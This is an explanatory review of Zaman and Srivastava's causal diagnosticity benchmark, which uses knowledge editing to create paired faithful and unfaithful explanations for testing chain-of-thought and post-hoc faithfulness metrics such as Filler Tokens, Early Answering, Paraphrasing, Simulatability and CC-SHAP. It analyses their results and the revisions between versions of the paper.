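# Causal diagnosticity: Zaman and Srivastava's test of faithfulness metrics for language model explanations

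## What do faithfulness metrics measure, and why do they need testing?

A language model that answers a question can also give reasons for its answer. Those reasons may read well but have little to do with how the model reached the answer. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer, and a faithfulness metric scores explanations on this. Researchers have proposed several such metrics, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests how well they work. Its framework, causal diagnosticity, uses pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and measures how often a metric scores the faithful one higher.

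### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the definition of faithfulness that most later work uses, and distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava illustrate the difference with a model that correctly answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. An explanation that mentions her singing is faithful, but one that gives her the wrong occupation or talks about her album sales is not, even though a reader might well accept it.

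Jacovi and Goldberg worried about settings like a courtroom, where a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation gives the actual reasons for it. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst kind in such a setting.

The timing of the explanation also matters. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have influenced the answer. A chain of thought (CoT) comes first and is part of the model's input when it generates the answer, so it can influence the answer, although the model might have given the same answer without it. Of the six metrics that Zaman and Srivastava test, Simulatability applies to post-hoc explanations, four "corruption" tests apply to chains of thought, and CC-SHAP applies to both.

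### Simulatability

Simulatability scores an explanation by how much it helps a second model, the simulator, predict the first model's answer. The simulator makes one prediction from the question alone and another from the question plus the explanation. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) defines the score as the simulator's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. An explanation with a positive score counts as faithful. On a single question the simulator is either right or wrong, so the score can only be 1, 0 or −1. Zaman and Srivastava use a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the simulator.

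The simulator has to be a different model, because the original model would predict its own answer perfectly without an explanation. This is also a weakness, because the method assumes, as Chan, Nie and colleagues note, that the simulator reasons about the task in much the same way as the model under study. They also treat an explanation that only states the answer as the one that should get the top score, so an explanation can do very well on this measure by giving the answer away.

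### The four corruption tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the corruption tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The tests damage the chain of thought and measure the effect on the answer.

| Test | Change to the chain of thought | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut it off partway | The answer changes |
| Filler Tokens | Replace it with dots | The answer changes |
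| Adding Mistakes | Put an error into it | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword it | The answer stays the same |

Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way a chain of thought could mislead. Early Answering and Adding Mistakes check whether the model had already settled on its answer before writing the reasoning. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, the model probably relied little on that reasoning. The results depended heavily on the task. The chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

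Filler Tokens tested whether a model uses the extra computation that a longer text allows for work it never writes down. If so, a row of dots should raise accuracy as much as real reasoning does. Lanham and colleagues found no such gain. Paraphrasing tested whether the exact wording of the reasoning carried information that people cannot read. If it did, rewording should destroy that information and lower accuracy, but accuracy hardly changed.

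In their original form, then, these last two tests compared accuracy over a whole set of questions and gave no verdict on any single explanation. Zaman and Srivastava need a score for each explanation, so they apply the rules in the table to individual cases. They also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous score. Take the probability that the model gives its top answer with the chain of thought intact, and the probability that it gives the same answer after the corruption:

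score = probability before − probability after

For Paraphrasing, where a stable answer is the desired result, the score is one minus this difference. The probabilities cover only the permitted answers (yes and no, or A and B), so they add up to one. If the corruption makes the model more confident, the score is negative, because Zaman and Srivastava do not want a rise in confidence to count as evidence of faithfulness. They report that using the absolute difference instead would change the results significantly.

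Zaman and Srivastava illustrate Early Answering with an example about the baseball player Satchel Paige. The prompt includes the false statement that Paige professionally plays hurling, then asks whether he professionally plays baseball. Planted facts like this one make the test pairs possible. The chain of thought reads "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball." With the full chain of thought, the model gives "No" a probability of 0.96. Early Answering keeps roughly the first third of the characters, which leaves "Satchel Paige profess". The probability of "No" falls to 0.05, so the score is 0.96 − 0.05 = 0.91, close to the maximum.

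Under this metric, the drop means that the model needed the missing words. But the false fact about hurling is still in the prompt after the cut, so the model could have answered "No" from that fact alone. Some of the drop may come from the broken-off word rather than the missing reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava raise this possibility about the metric in general.

The paper's other worked examples are less clear-cut. In the Filler Tokens example, the model has to count the animals among a dog, a saxophone and a horse. Replacing its reasoning with dots raises its confidence from 0.85 to 0.95, which gives a score of about −0.1. In the Adding Mistakes example, a helper model changes "Tokyo is a city in Japan" to "Tokyo is a city in desert". The probability of the right answer to an analogy question then drops from 0.99 to 0.42, which gives a score of 0.57.

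The Paraphrasing example asks whether *The Hunger Games* was P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book. The probability of the model's original answer falls from 0.59 to 0.36, so the score is 1 − 0.23 = 0.77. (The paper prints −0.77, which does not follow from its formula.) Besides rewording the text, the helper model added a conclusion, "No", that the original did not state. Since there are only two possible answers, a fall to 0.36 means that the model changed its answer, which the yes-or-no version of the test would count as unfaithful. A score of 0.77 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores that the same metric gives to other explanations.

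All four tests measure only whether the answer depends on the text, but a text can describe the model's reasoning correctly even if the answer doesn't depend on it. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues call the first property causal faithfulness and the second explanatory faithfulness. They expect explanations to become less causal as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A corruption test would then give low scores to explanations that may be accurate.

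### CC-SHAP

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) proposed CC-SHAP, a metric that doesn't require damaged text. It compares the parts of the question that mattered for the answer with the parts that mattered for the explanation.

1. For each token of the question (a word or piece of a word), estimate its Shapley value for the answer. This is the average change in the answer's probability when the token joins some subset of the other tokens, with the rest masked.
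2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values. Every token now has a share between −1 and 1, and a token that counts against the answer keeps its minus sign.
3. Do the same for each token of the explanation, and average the shares over the whole explanation.
4. Compare the two lists of shares. The score is one minus the cosine distance between them.

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is high when the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the question in similar proportions, which counts as faithful. If the answer depends mostly on the name "Rihanna" and the explanation depends mostly on some other word, the score is low. The number of subsets doubles with each extra token, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample only a few, but one example still takes about four minutes.

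Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP, like the other tests in use, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because none of these tests establishes whether the explanation matches the model's internal process. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. Zaman and Srivastava keep the name "faithfulness metrics" and test how well the scores track faithfulness when it is known which explanation is faithful.

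### Why there is no answer key

Faithfulness metrics are hard to check because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so there are no explanations whose faithfulness is already known to test them on. Human ratings do not solve this. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it, and that human ratings measure plausibility instead. Lanham and colleagues call the lack of ground truth a key limitation of their own work, and add that it leaves unclear how much weight each of their tests deserves. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still describes every existing metric as a proxy.

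This matters more because the metrics disagree. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on the same models and questions. When LLaMA 2-7b judged whether one sentence follows from another, the share of its explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. The 65% comes from a test of post-hoc explanations, so it is not fully comparable with the results for chains of thought, which ranged from 1% to 58%.

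GPT-2, an old and weak model, shows how such gaps can arise. On the same task, it passed Paraphrasing 100% of the time and Early Answering, Filler Tokens and Adding Mistakes 0% of the time. GPT-2 hardly reacts to changes in the text, and an answer that stays the same passes Paraphrasing but fails the other three tests. These scores are therefore weak evidence about its explanations.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two other metrics on the same explanations and found that they gave opposite labels to about half of them. Part of this disagreement is an artefact of how the study labelled one metric's scores, with the top quarter counted as faithful and the rest as unfaithful. Still, the two metrics disagreed with each other about as often as a coin toss would disagree with either one. Disagreement alone does not show which metric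 is better.

### Diagnosticity

In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) found the same problem with feature attributions, an older kind of explanation that gives each word of the input a number for how much it mattered to the prediction. In one example, they compared attributions from four methods for a line from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One metric ranked the attribution from a method called LIME as the best of the four, while another ranked it as the worst.

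To decide which metrics deserve trust, they defined diagnosticity. Take two explanations of the same prediction, *u* and *v*, where *u* is the more faithful. The diagnosticity of a metric *F* is the probability that *F* also ranks *u* above *v*:

D(F) = P(u ≻_F v | u ≻ v)

In practice, diagnosticity is the share of test pairs that a metric orders correctly. A perfect metric gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5. Only the order within each pair counts, so the same test works for metrics with different scales.

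The definition assumes that someone knows which explanation is more faithful, and Chan, Kong and Liang admit that this is close to a paradox. They therefore used pairs in which *u* is very likely the more faithful. For *v*, they gave every word a random number between 0 and 1, without using the model. For *u*, they used the output of an established attribution method such as LIME, which at least queries the model. They proved that if the probability of a pair being in the wrong order is below some small ε, the error in the measured diagnosticity is also below ε. They did not measure ε but assumed it was small, which seems reasonable when *v* is random.

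The trick does not work for explanations in words. A random attribution has one number per word, like a real one, so a metric can process it in the same way. But a metric could score random text below a real explanation merely because the text is gibberish, and so pass the test even if it cannot distinguish true reasons from false ones. Using a random but sensible sentence does not solve the problem, because the sentence might happen to be faithful. The explanations that mislead people are fluent, relevant and wrong about the model, so a useful test needs an unfaithful explanation that reads as well as the faithful one. Zaman and Srivastava get such pairs through knowledge editing, which changes a fact that the model relies on.

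## How are explanations built so that one is known to be faithful?

Zaman and Srivastava start from a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?" and make two edited versions of the same model. One edit changes Rihanna's occupation to researcher, and the other changes it to lawyer. Both versions should answer "No", but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one version is unfaithful to the other.

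### Edit, explain, score

The procedure has three stages.

1. Edit the model twice, once with each false fact.
2. Write an explanation to match each edit: "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
3. Pick one edited version, say the one with the researcher fact, and use it to run the metric on both explanations. The researcher explanation is the faithful one, so it should get the higher score.

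The two explanations differ by one word and read equally well. Both are false about the real Rihanna, so a metric cannot distinguish them by scoring true statements higher.

Call the edited versions A and B, and their explanations *a* and *b*. Let F_A(*a*) be the score that metric *F* gives to explanation *a* when the model is A. Each pair then earns the metric some credit, *d*:

- *d* = 1 if F_A(*a*) > F_A(*b*)
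- *d* = 0.5 if F_A(*a*) = F_A(*b*)
- *d* = 0 if F_A(*a*) < F_A(*b*)

Causal diagnosticity is the average credit over the set *Z* of all pairs:

D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ d

A metric that orders two pairs correctly, ties on a third and gets a fourth wrong has a causal diagnosticity of (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. Half credit for ties keeps the baseline at 0.5 even for a metric like Simulatability, which has only three possible scores and so often ties.

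Both scores in a comparison come from the same model. In most of the tasks, either version can do the scoring, as long as the labels are swapped to match.

### Two ways to edit a model

In-context editing (ICE) puts the new fact in the prompt, along with an instruction to use it when answering. The weights stay the same, so the two "edited models" are one model with two different prompts. The metrics alter only the explanation, not the new fact.

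MEMIT changes the model's weights instead, and the prompt doesn't mention the edits. It represents a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as Rihanna, "is" and "a singer". It locates the layers that store such facts, then adjusts their weights so that the model predicts a new object for the same subject and relation. It can make thousands of edits at once.

Zaman and Srivastava use ICE for their main experiments and MEMIT as a check. MEMIT can only handle facts that fit the triplet format, which rules out their most complex task, and it needs careful tuning for each model. They also cite Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) as evidence that facts in the prompt carry over better into multi-step reasoning. That paper, *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it. If Lionel Messi joins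 a team in another country, for example, his country of residence should change too. On a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, stating the new fact in the prompt beat the methods that change weights, although it still left a lot of room for improvement.

### Why the explanations are synthetic

In the formal definition, each edited model writes its own explanation. The main experiments instead use synthetic explanations, most of them produced from templates and the rest written by GPT-4o, because a model's own explanation may not mention the edited fact. It would then be impossible to tell which edited model the explanation fits. When Zaman and Srivastava had one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, generate its own explanations, the explanations often failed to reflect the edits on two of the four tasks.

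Zaman and Srivastava use synthetic explanations, which the model under test did not write, and accept that these are less realistic. An explanation counts as faithful if it gives the reason the edited model ought to have. For the chain-of-thought metrics, they insert the explanation into the model's reply as if the model had written it, and the model then answers.

Some metrics don't fit the design because the explanations are fixed in advance. Counterfactual Edits, for example, inserts a word into the question and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the model explains its new answer, and that explanation counts as unfaithful if it leaves out the inserted word. The metric therefore evaluates a newly generated explanation instead of the prepared pair. Zaman and Srivastava still tested it in the first version of their paper, where it scored zero on every task with both models,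 probably because its scores were tied and that version gave no credit for ties. They left it out of the final version.

The design also excludes metrics that give one score to a whole dataset, or that use statistics from the rest of the dataset to score a single explanation.

### The four tasks

| Task | Example question | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | Not stated |
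| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country? | Both are cities in those countries | Both are the capitals of those countries | 1,000 pairs |
| Object Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple and grape are | Dog and grape are | 1,000 questions |
| Multi-hop Reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | No, he has 3 and Eastwood has 7 | No, he has 4 and Eastwood has 7 | 200 examples |

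FactCheck, the simplest task, takes its facts from COUNTERFACT, a dataset for testing knowledge editing. A language model turned each statement into a yes-or-no question. Zaman and Srivastava took the false alternatives from WikiData, a public database of facts, choosing items of the same kind as the true answer. FactCheck is the only task in which the edit should change the answer. The true answer about Rihanna is "Yes", so a "No" is some evidence that the edit worked. In the other three tasks, an unedited model should give the same answer as the edited ones, so a correct answer is little evidence that the edit had any effect.

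For Analogy, Zaman and Srivastava took the capital and one other city from each country, then edited the model to make the other city the capital for half of the countries. Each question combines a country whose capital was changed with one whose capital was not. If the edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the model can still match Paris with France, but only because Paris is a French city, so the explanation about cities is faithful and the one about capitals is not. The explanations have to be scored with the model that has the changed capital. In the other version, Paris is both a French city and the capital, so either explanation could be faithful.

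Object Counting adapts a task from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. It covers five categories, including everyday objects, occupations and companies, with five types in each and ten examples of each type. Each question lists three to six items. Half ask how many items belong to a type, and half ask whether all or any do. The edits move items between types without changing the answer. If "countertop" becomes a fruit and "grape" becomes furniture, a list of countertop, grape and kiwifruit still contains two fruits.

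In the paper's worked example for this task, the planted facts are that a dog is an animal and a saxophone is a musical instrument. Both are true, so the faithful explanation is also the true one, and a metric that only favoured true statements would get this pair right. FactCheck doesn't have this problem, because both of its explanations are false.

The Multi-hop Reasoning task uses StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several facts to answer. GPT-4o changed one fact per question in two ways that kept the answer the same, then wrote the explanations, and Zaman and Srivastava checked the results by hand. Sometimes other facts had to change as well. An example in the GPT-4o instructions asks whether the original James Bond actor was born near the Washington Monument. Moving Sean Connery's birthplace from Scotland to India or Germany keeps the answer at "no", but the distance to Washington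 has to change too. Zaman and Srivastava expected this task to be the hardest for the metrics, because the two explanations share most of their wording and reasoning.

### Are the labels right?

The labels are right only if the edit worked and the model's answer came from the edited fact. Zaman and Srivastava check the edits with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. A model edited so that Rihanna is a researcher should give the researcher explanation a lower perplexity than the other explanation in the pair. They count how often the faithful explanation has the lower perplexity.

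Under ICE, this is true of almost every FactCheck pair. Multi-hop Reasoning and Object Counting come next, but Analogy falls below 50%, which is worse than guessing. Zaman and Srivastava think this is probably because the edits contradict very well-known facts about capital cities, and they say the ICE results on Analogy should be considered unreliable.

The wording may also matter, because the two Analogy explanations use different phrases ("the capital of" and "is a city in"), and a model may find one phrase more predictable than the other regardless of the edit.

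The near-perfect result on FactCheck is weaker evidence than it looks because, under ICE, the planted fact is in the prompt and the explanation often repeats it almost word for word. In the Satchel Paige example, both contain the phrase "professionally plays the sport hurling". A model that tends to repeat its prompt would assign this explanation a high probability even if the fact had no effect on its answer.

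MEMIT avoids this problem because the fact is not in the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it did significantly better than ICE on Analogy and Object Counting, but on FactCheck the success rate fell by nearly 50%, to roughly chance. So neither method provides reliable labels for every task.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) may explain MEMIT's poor result on FactCheck. It studies edits that pass the usual tests but fail when the prompt brings up the old fact. In one of its tests, the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" and then has the model complete a sentence about who the president is. FactCheck questions likewise name the old fact and ask whether it is true.

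Xie and colleagues tested MEMIT on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, with facts from COUNTERFACT. The edits succeeded at least 98% of the time on the standard test, but the model went back to the old answer in 31% to 37% of the trials that brought up the old fact, with the highest rate for prompts that open with a yes-or-no question. These rates are probably higher than they would be for edits in general, because they built their test set from cases in which an edit had already failed in this way.

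The perplexity check also does not show whether the answer came from the edited fact. In the *Hunger Games* example from the Multi-hop task, the explanation supports "no" because the book came out after Wodehouse died, but the model chooses "yes". Such an explanation can hardly be the reason for the model's choice, yet it still counts as the faithful one in its pair. Zaman and Srivastava describe no step that removes such cases.

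Chains of thought raise a further difficulty, because the model reads the explanation before it answers. To score the unfaithful explanation, the test gives the model a prompt in which Rihanna is a researcher and a chain of thought in which she is a lawyer. Labelling this explanation unfaithful assumes that the model still bases its answer on the fact in the prompt.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give some reason to doubt this in *Believe It or Not*. They planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B and tested how reliably its answers stayed consistent with them. When the facts were in the prompt, the model used them in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven after the prompt stated that cakes bake at 450°F. This supports using ICE. But when a second model argued against the planted facts over four turns, the first model's answers often stopped agreeing with them. AlphaEdit, a weight-editing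 method similar to MEMIT, did poorly even on the related tasks, although the facts were more complicated than those it was designed for.

Four turns of argument put far more pressure on a planted fact than one contrary sentence does. But Slocum and colleagues used the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, while ICE simply states the fact and asks the model to use it. If the model does switch to the lawyer fact, the explanation labelled unfaithful gives the real reason for its answer, so the label is wrong. The answer is "No" either way, so it would not reveal the switch.

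## Which metrics passed, and does the ranking hold?

In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava ran the metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with ICE and synthetic explanations. Filler Tokens did best, as the only metric that scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. The table gives the causal diagnosticity scores, with Gemma first and Qwen second.

| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop | Copeland score |
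|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chain of thought** | | | | | |
| Filler Tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 | 29 |
| Early Answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 | 18 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 | 13 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 | 12 |
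| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 | 8 |
| **Post-hoc** | | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 | 5 |
| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 | 3 |

The Copeland score counts how often a metric beat another on the same task and model. It compares each chain-of-thought metric with four others across eight combinations of task and model, so the maximum is 32. It compares the two post-hoc metrics only with each other, so their maximum is 8.

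Filler Tokens lost only three of its 32 comparisons, all on Analogy, where the labels are unreliable. Without Analogy, it won all 24, and Early Answering came second with 14. But the Copeland score doesn't account for margins, so a lead of 0.630 to 0.614 over Adding Mistakes on Object Counting counts as much as the large leads on FactCheck. FactCheck was the only task on which Filler Tokens was significantly better than every other metric with both models.

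The other metrics gave inconsistent results. Early Answering did well on FactCheck but fell below 0.5 on Multi-hop Reasoning. CC-SHAP scored 0.318 on Analogy with Qwen and 0.939 with Gemma. Paraphrasing scored below 0.5 in half of its measurements. Zaman and Srivastava write that only Filler Tokens significantly beat chance on Multi-hop Reasoning, which seems to conflict with CC-SHAP's score of 0.658 for post-hoc explanations with Gemma.

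Zaman and Srivastava suspected that some of the differences between the two models arose because Early Answering cut words off partway, so they tried cutting the explanations at more natural points, such as before a comma followed by "while". The gap between the models narrowed on three tasks but widened on Analogy. Gemma's probabilities barely moved under Early Answering and Filler Tokens, but even a tiny difference in the right direction earns full credit.

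### Why the first version reached a different verdict

In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics "often fail to surpass a random baseline". They called Paraphrasing the most reliable, because it significantly beat 0.5 in five of eight measurements.

That version scored a corruption test by the absolute change in the answer's probability and gave no credit for ties. The final version uses the signed change and gives half credit for ties. Some scores changed substantially between the two versions.

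| Metric | Model and task | February 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | Gemma, FactCheck | 0.280 | 0.893 |
| Filler Tokens | Gemma, Object Counting | 0.266 | 0.843 |
| Filler Tokens | Qwen, FactCheck | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| Paraphrasing | Qwen, Object Counting | 0.609 | 0.425 |
| Simulatability | Qwen, FactCheck | 0.013 | 0.501 |

In the animal-counting example, dots raised the model's confidence in its answer from 0.85 to 0.95. The absolute change of 0.10 looks like modest evidence of faithfulness, but the signed change is −0.10. Zaman and Srivastava switched to the signed change so that a rise in confidence would not count as such evidence.

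Dropping the sign can also reverse the order within a pair. Suppose the unfaithful explanation in this pair had left the model at 0.80, and dots again raised it to 0.95. The signed scores would be −0.10 for the faithful explanation and −0.15 for the unfaithful one, which is the correct order. The absolute scores would be 0.10 and 0.15, so the unfaithful explanation would rank higher.

The sign must account for the largest changes in the table. Half credit for ties can only raise a score, so it cannot explain the fall in Paraphrasing. It also cannot explain all of the rise in Filler Tokens on Gemma's FactCheck pairs. If every pair that earned nothing in the first version had been a tie, the score would have risen only to 0.280 + 0.720/2 = 0.64. The score rose to 0.893, so at least half of the pairs must have switched order.

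Two explanations can switch order only if the dots raised the model's confidence for at least one of them. So Gemma's confidence in its answer was often higher after a row of dots than after an explanation, probably because the planted fact in the prompt was enough to produce the answer. Qwen's score on the same task hardly changed, which suggests that dots usually lowered its confidence.

These calculations assume that nothing else changed between the versions. CC-SHAP provides a check, since it doesn't use the change in probability and should rarely tie. Its scores are identical in both versions on FactCheck, Analogy and Object Counting. On Multi-hop Reasoning they change (from 0.560 to 0.658 for post-hoc explanations with Gemma), so something else must have changed on that task.

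### Ties and yes-or-no scores

Simulatability's scores near 0.5 come mostly from ties. In the first version, which counted only outright wins, it scored 0.013 on FactCheck with Qwen. Giving half credit for ties raised that to 0.501, so about 98% of the pairs must have been ties, where the metric scored both explanations the same.

The same thing happens to the corruption tests in their original yes-or-no form. Zaman and Srivastava compared this form with the continuous scores on Qwen, and the continuous version did better in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was 66%, for Filler Tokens on FactCheck, which rose from 0.500 to 0.828. The yes-or-no version did better in the other four, three of which involve Paraphrasing. Zaman and Srivastava describe these four differences as generally small and not statistically significant, although Paraphrasing scored 0.106 lower on Object Counting with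 the continuous version.

The first version made the advantage look much bigger because it gave no credit for ties. On FactCheck, it scored yes-or-no Filler Tokens at 0.008 and continuous Filler Tokens at 0.824, and the missing credit accounted for more than half of that gap. The remaining advantage is real, because a metric that ties on nearly every pair is little help in choosing between two explanations.

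### Changing the edit, the explanation or the model

Zaman and Srivastava also varied the conditions, using only Qwen models. Here are the results for Filler Tokens.

| Condition | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (7B) | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| MEMIT instead of ICE | 0.498 | 0.768 | 0.496 | Not tested |
| Model's own explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
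| 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.578 | 0.934 | 0.663 | 0.640 |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 0.692 | 0.358 | 0.942 | 0.500 |
| 72B, instruction-tuned | 0.538 | 0.218 | 0.903 | 0.678 |

With MEMIT, Filler Tokens is at chance on two of the three tasks, but it still has the highest Copeland score, 9.5 out of a possible 12, because most other metrics were at chance or worse. The FactCheck result is weak evidence about the metric, since the MEMIT edits themselves were at about chance on that task. The Object Counting result is more of a problem, because Filler Tokens fell from 0.630 with ICE to 0.496 with MEMIT, even though MEMIT's edits worked better there and should have given better labels. The best score on that task was 0.580, from CC-SHAP.

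When the model wrote its own explanations, Paraphrasing ranked first with a Copeland score of 14 out of 16. Early Answering scored 9 and Filler Tokens scored 7. Paraphrasing scored 0.596 on FactCheck and 0.670 on Multi-hop Reasoning, while Filler Tokens was close to 0.5 on every task. Poor labels may explain part of this, because the explanations for Analogy and Object Counting often did not mention the edit. But Zaman and Srivastava do not report that problem for FactCheck or Multi-hop Reasoning, where Filler Tokens also lost its advantage.

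Zaman and Srivastava report that the differences between ICE and MEMIT are significant only on FactCheck, and that the differences between synthetic and model-generated explanations are not significant. They conclude that the editing method does not substantially affect the overall results. This conclusion is too generous, because they do not say whether they tested each metric separately or all of them together, and a test on all of them could easily miss a large change in one. If the Object Counting scores use all 1,000 questions, each has a standard error of at most about 0.016, so a fall of 0.134 is much larger than noise would explain.

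The first version supported the same conclusion with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the ICE and MEMIT scores. These correlations are not very strong evidence, because two outliers are enough to produce a high correlation. In that version, Simulatability and Counterfactual Edits scored close to zero under both methods because ties received no credit.

The tests of model size used only instruction-tuned models, with the two larger ones compressed. Scores showed no consistent trend with size. The score for Filler Tokens rose from 0.663 at 7B to 0.903 at 72B on Object Counting, but fell from 0.934 to 0.218 on Analogy. In the appendix, Zaman and Srivastava write that Filler Tokens "scales inversely in Object Counting", but their numbers show the opposite. The statement fits the paper's first version, where the score fell from 0.330 to 0.084, so it was probably left over from that version.

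Of the four metrics tested at 72B, Filler Tokens scored highest on Object Counting and Multi-hop Reasoning, but Paraphrasing beat it on FactCheck by 0.758 to 0.538. Even at the same model size, switching from the main Qwen model to the instruction-tuned one lowered Filler Tokens' score on FactCheck from 0.828 to 0.578. That drop is larger than the gap between Filler Tokens and Early Answering in the main experiment.

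### What Filler Tokens compares in this test

The original Filler Tokens test replaces every character with three dots, so a longer explanation leaves a longer row of dots. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing the whole explanation with a single filler, such as one set of three dots. This raised the score from 0.828 to 0.948 on FactCheck with Qwen and from 0.585 to 0.765 on Multi-hop Reasoning with Gemma. Only Object Counting showed little change. They take the gains as a sign that more natural corruptions make the metric more robust.

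Their definitions suggest another reason, which they do not discuss. Write P(*y* | *a*) for the probability that the edited model gives answer *y* after reading explanation *a*, and let *f* be the filler. If both explanations lead the model to the same top answer, the scores are:

score of *a* = P(*y* | *a*) − P(*y* | *f*)

score of *b* = P(*y* | *b*) − P(*y* | *f*)

With a single fixed filler, the corrupted prompt is the same for both explanations, so the second term is the same too. It cancels when the scores are compared:

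score of *a* − score of *b* = P(*y* | *a*) − P(*y* | *b*)

The metric then gives a better score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. The corruption has no effect on the ranking.

The results for different fillers fit this well. Zaman and Srivastava tried dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and pilcrows (¶). With a single filler, all five scored 0.948 on FactCheck with Qwen and 0.786 on Analogy. On Object Counting the scores ranged from 0.645 to 0.669. The cancellation allows for this variation, because the filler affects the score again if the two explanations lead to different answers. That should happen more often on harder tasks, and Object Counting is one of the two tasks on which the models were least accurate.

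In the original version, the filler term cancels only roughly. "Researcher" has four more letters than "lawyer", so its row has twelve more dots, and the model's confidence may shift a little with the length. The single filler removes this source of noise, which could explain the higher scores even if naturalness plays no part.

Filler Tokens can still be useful outside the benchmark. To find out whether a model relied on a particular chain of thought, a researcher needs to know what the model's confidence in its answer would have been without it, which the filler term estimates. The benchmark hardly tests this part of the metric because it compares two explanations of the same answer.

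Under ICE, the faithful explanation usually makes the model more confident. This is meant to happen because the model bases its answer on the planted fact, which the faithful explanation supports. But the faithful explanation also repeats the prompt, while the unfaithful one contradicts it. A model might become less confident whenever it reads conflicting statements, whatever its answer is based on. Some of the score may therefore measure agreement between the explanation and the prompt, which a person could check by reading both.

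MEMIT should help separate these possibilities, because it leaves the fact out of the prompt. The fall to chance on Object Counting suggests that agreement with the prompt matters. The 0.768 on Analogy suggests the opposite, but the different wording of the two Analogy explanations could produce that score. The faithful explanation always contains "is a city in", so a model would score high if it favours this phrase and low if it disfavours it. This could be why Analogy scores vary so widely between models.

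The same algebra may explain some of Paraphrasing's low scores. Its formula, 1 − (probability before − probability after), subtracts the model's confidence after the intact explanation, while the Filler Tokens formula adds it. If that confidence accounts for most of the difference within a pair, the two metrics will give opposite rankings. They nearly do on Object Counting, where Filler Tokens scored 0.942 at 32B and 0.903 at 72B, and Paraphrasing scored 0.117 and 0.137. A score of 0.117 is far below random, and reversing the metric's verdicts would raise it to about 0.88.

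Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning. If it does, the two probabilities should be similar and the confidence term should have little effect. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found that their own paraphrases altered the reasoning substantially and changed the model's answer twice as often as Adding Mistakes did. They therefore treat Paraphrasing as damage to the reasoning and count a drop in confidence as a sign that the model relied on it, the reverse of Zaman and Srivastava's rule. However, they also paraphrase differently, rewording the first three quarters of the text and letting the model write the rest.

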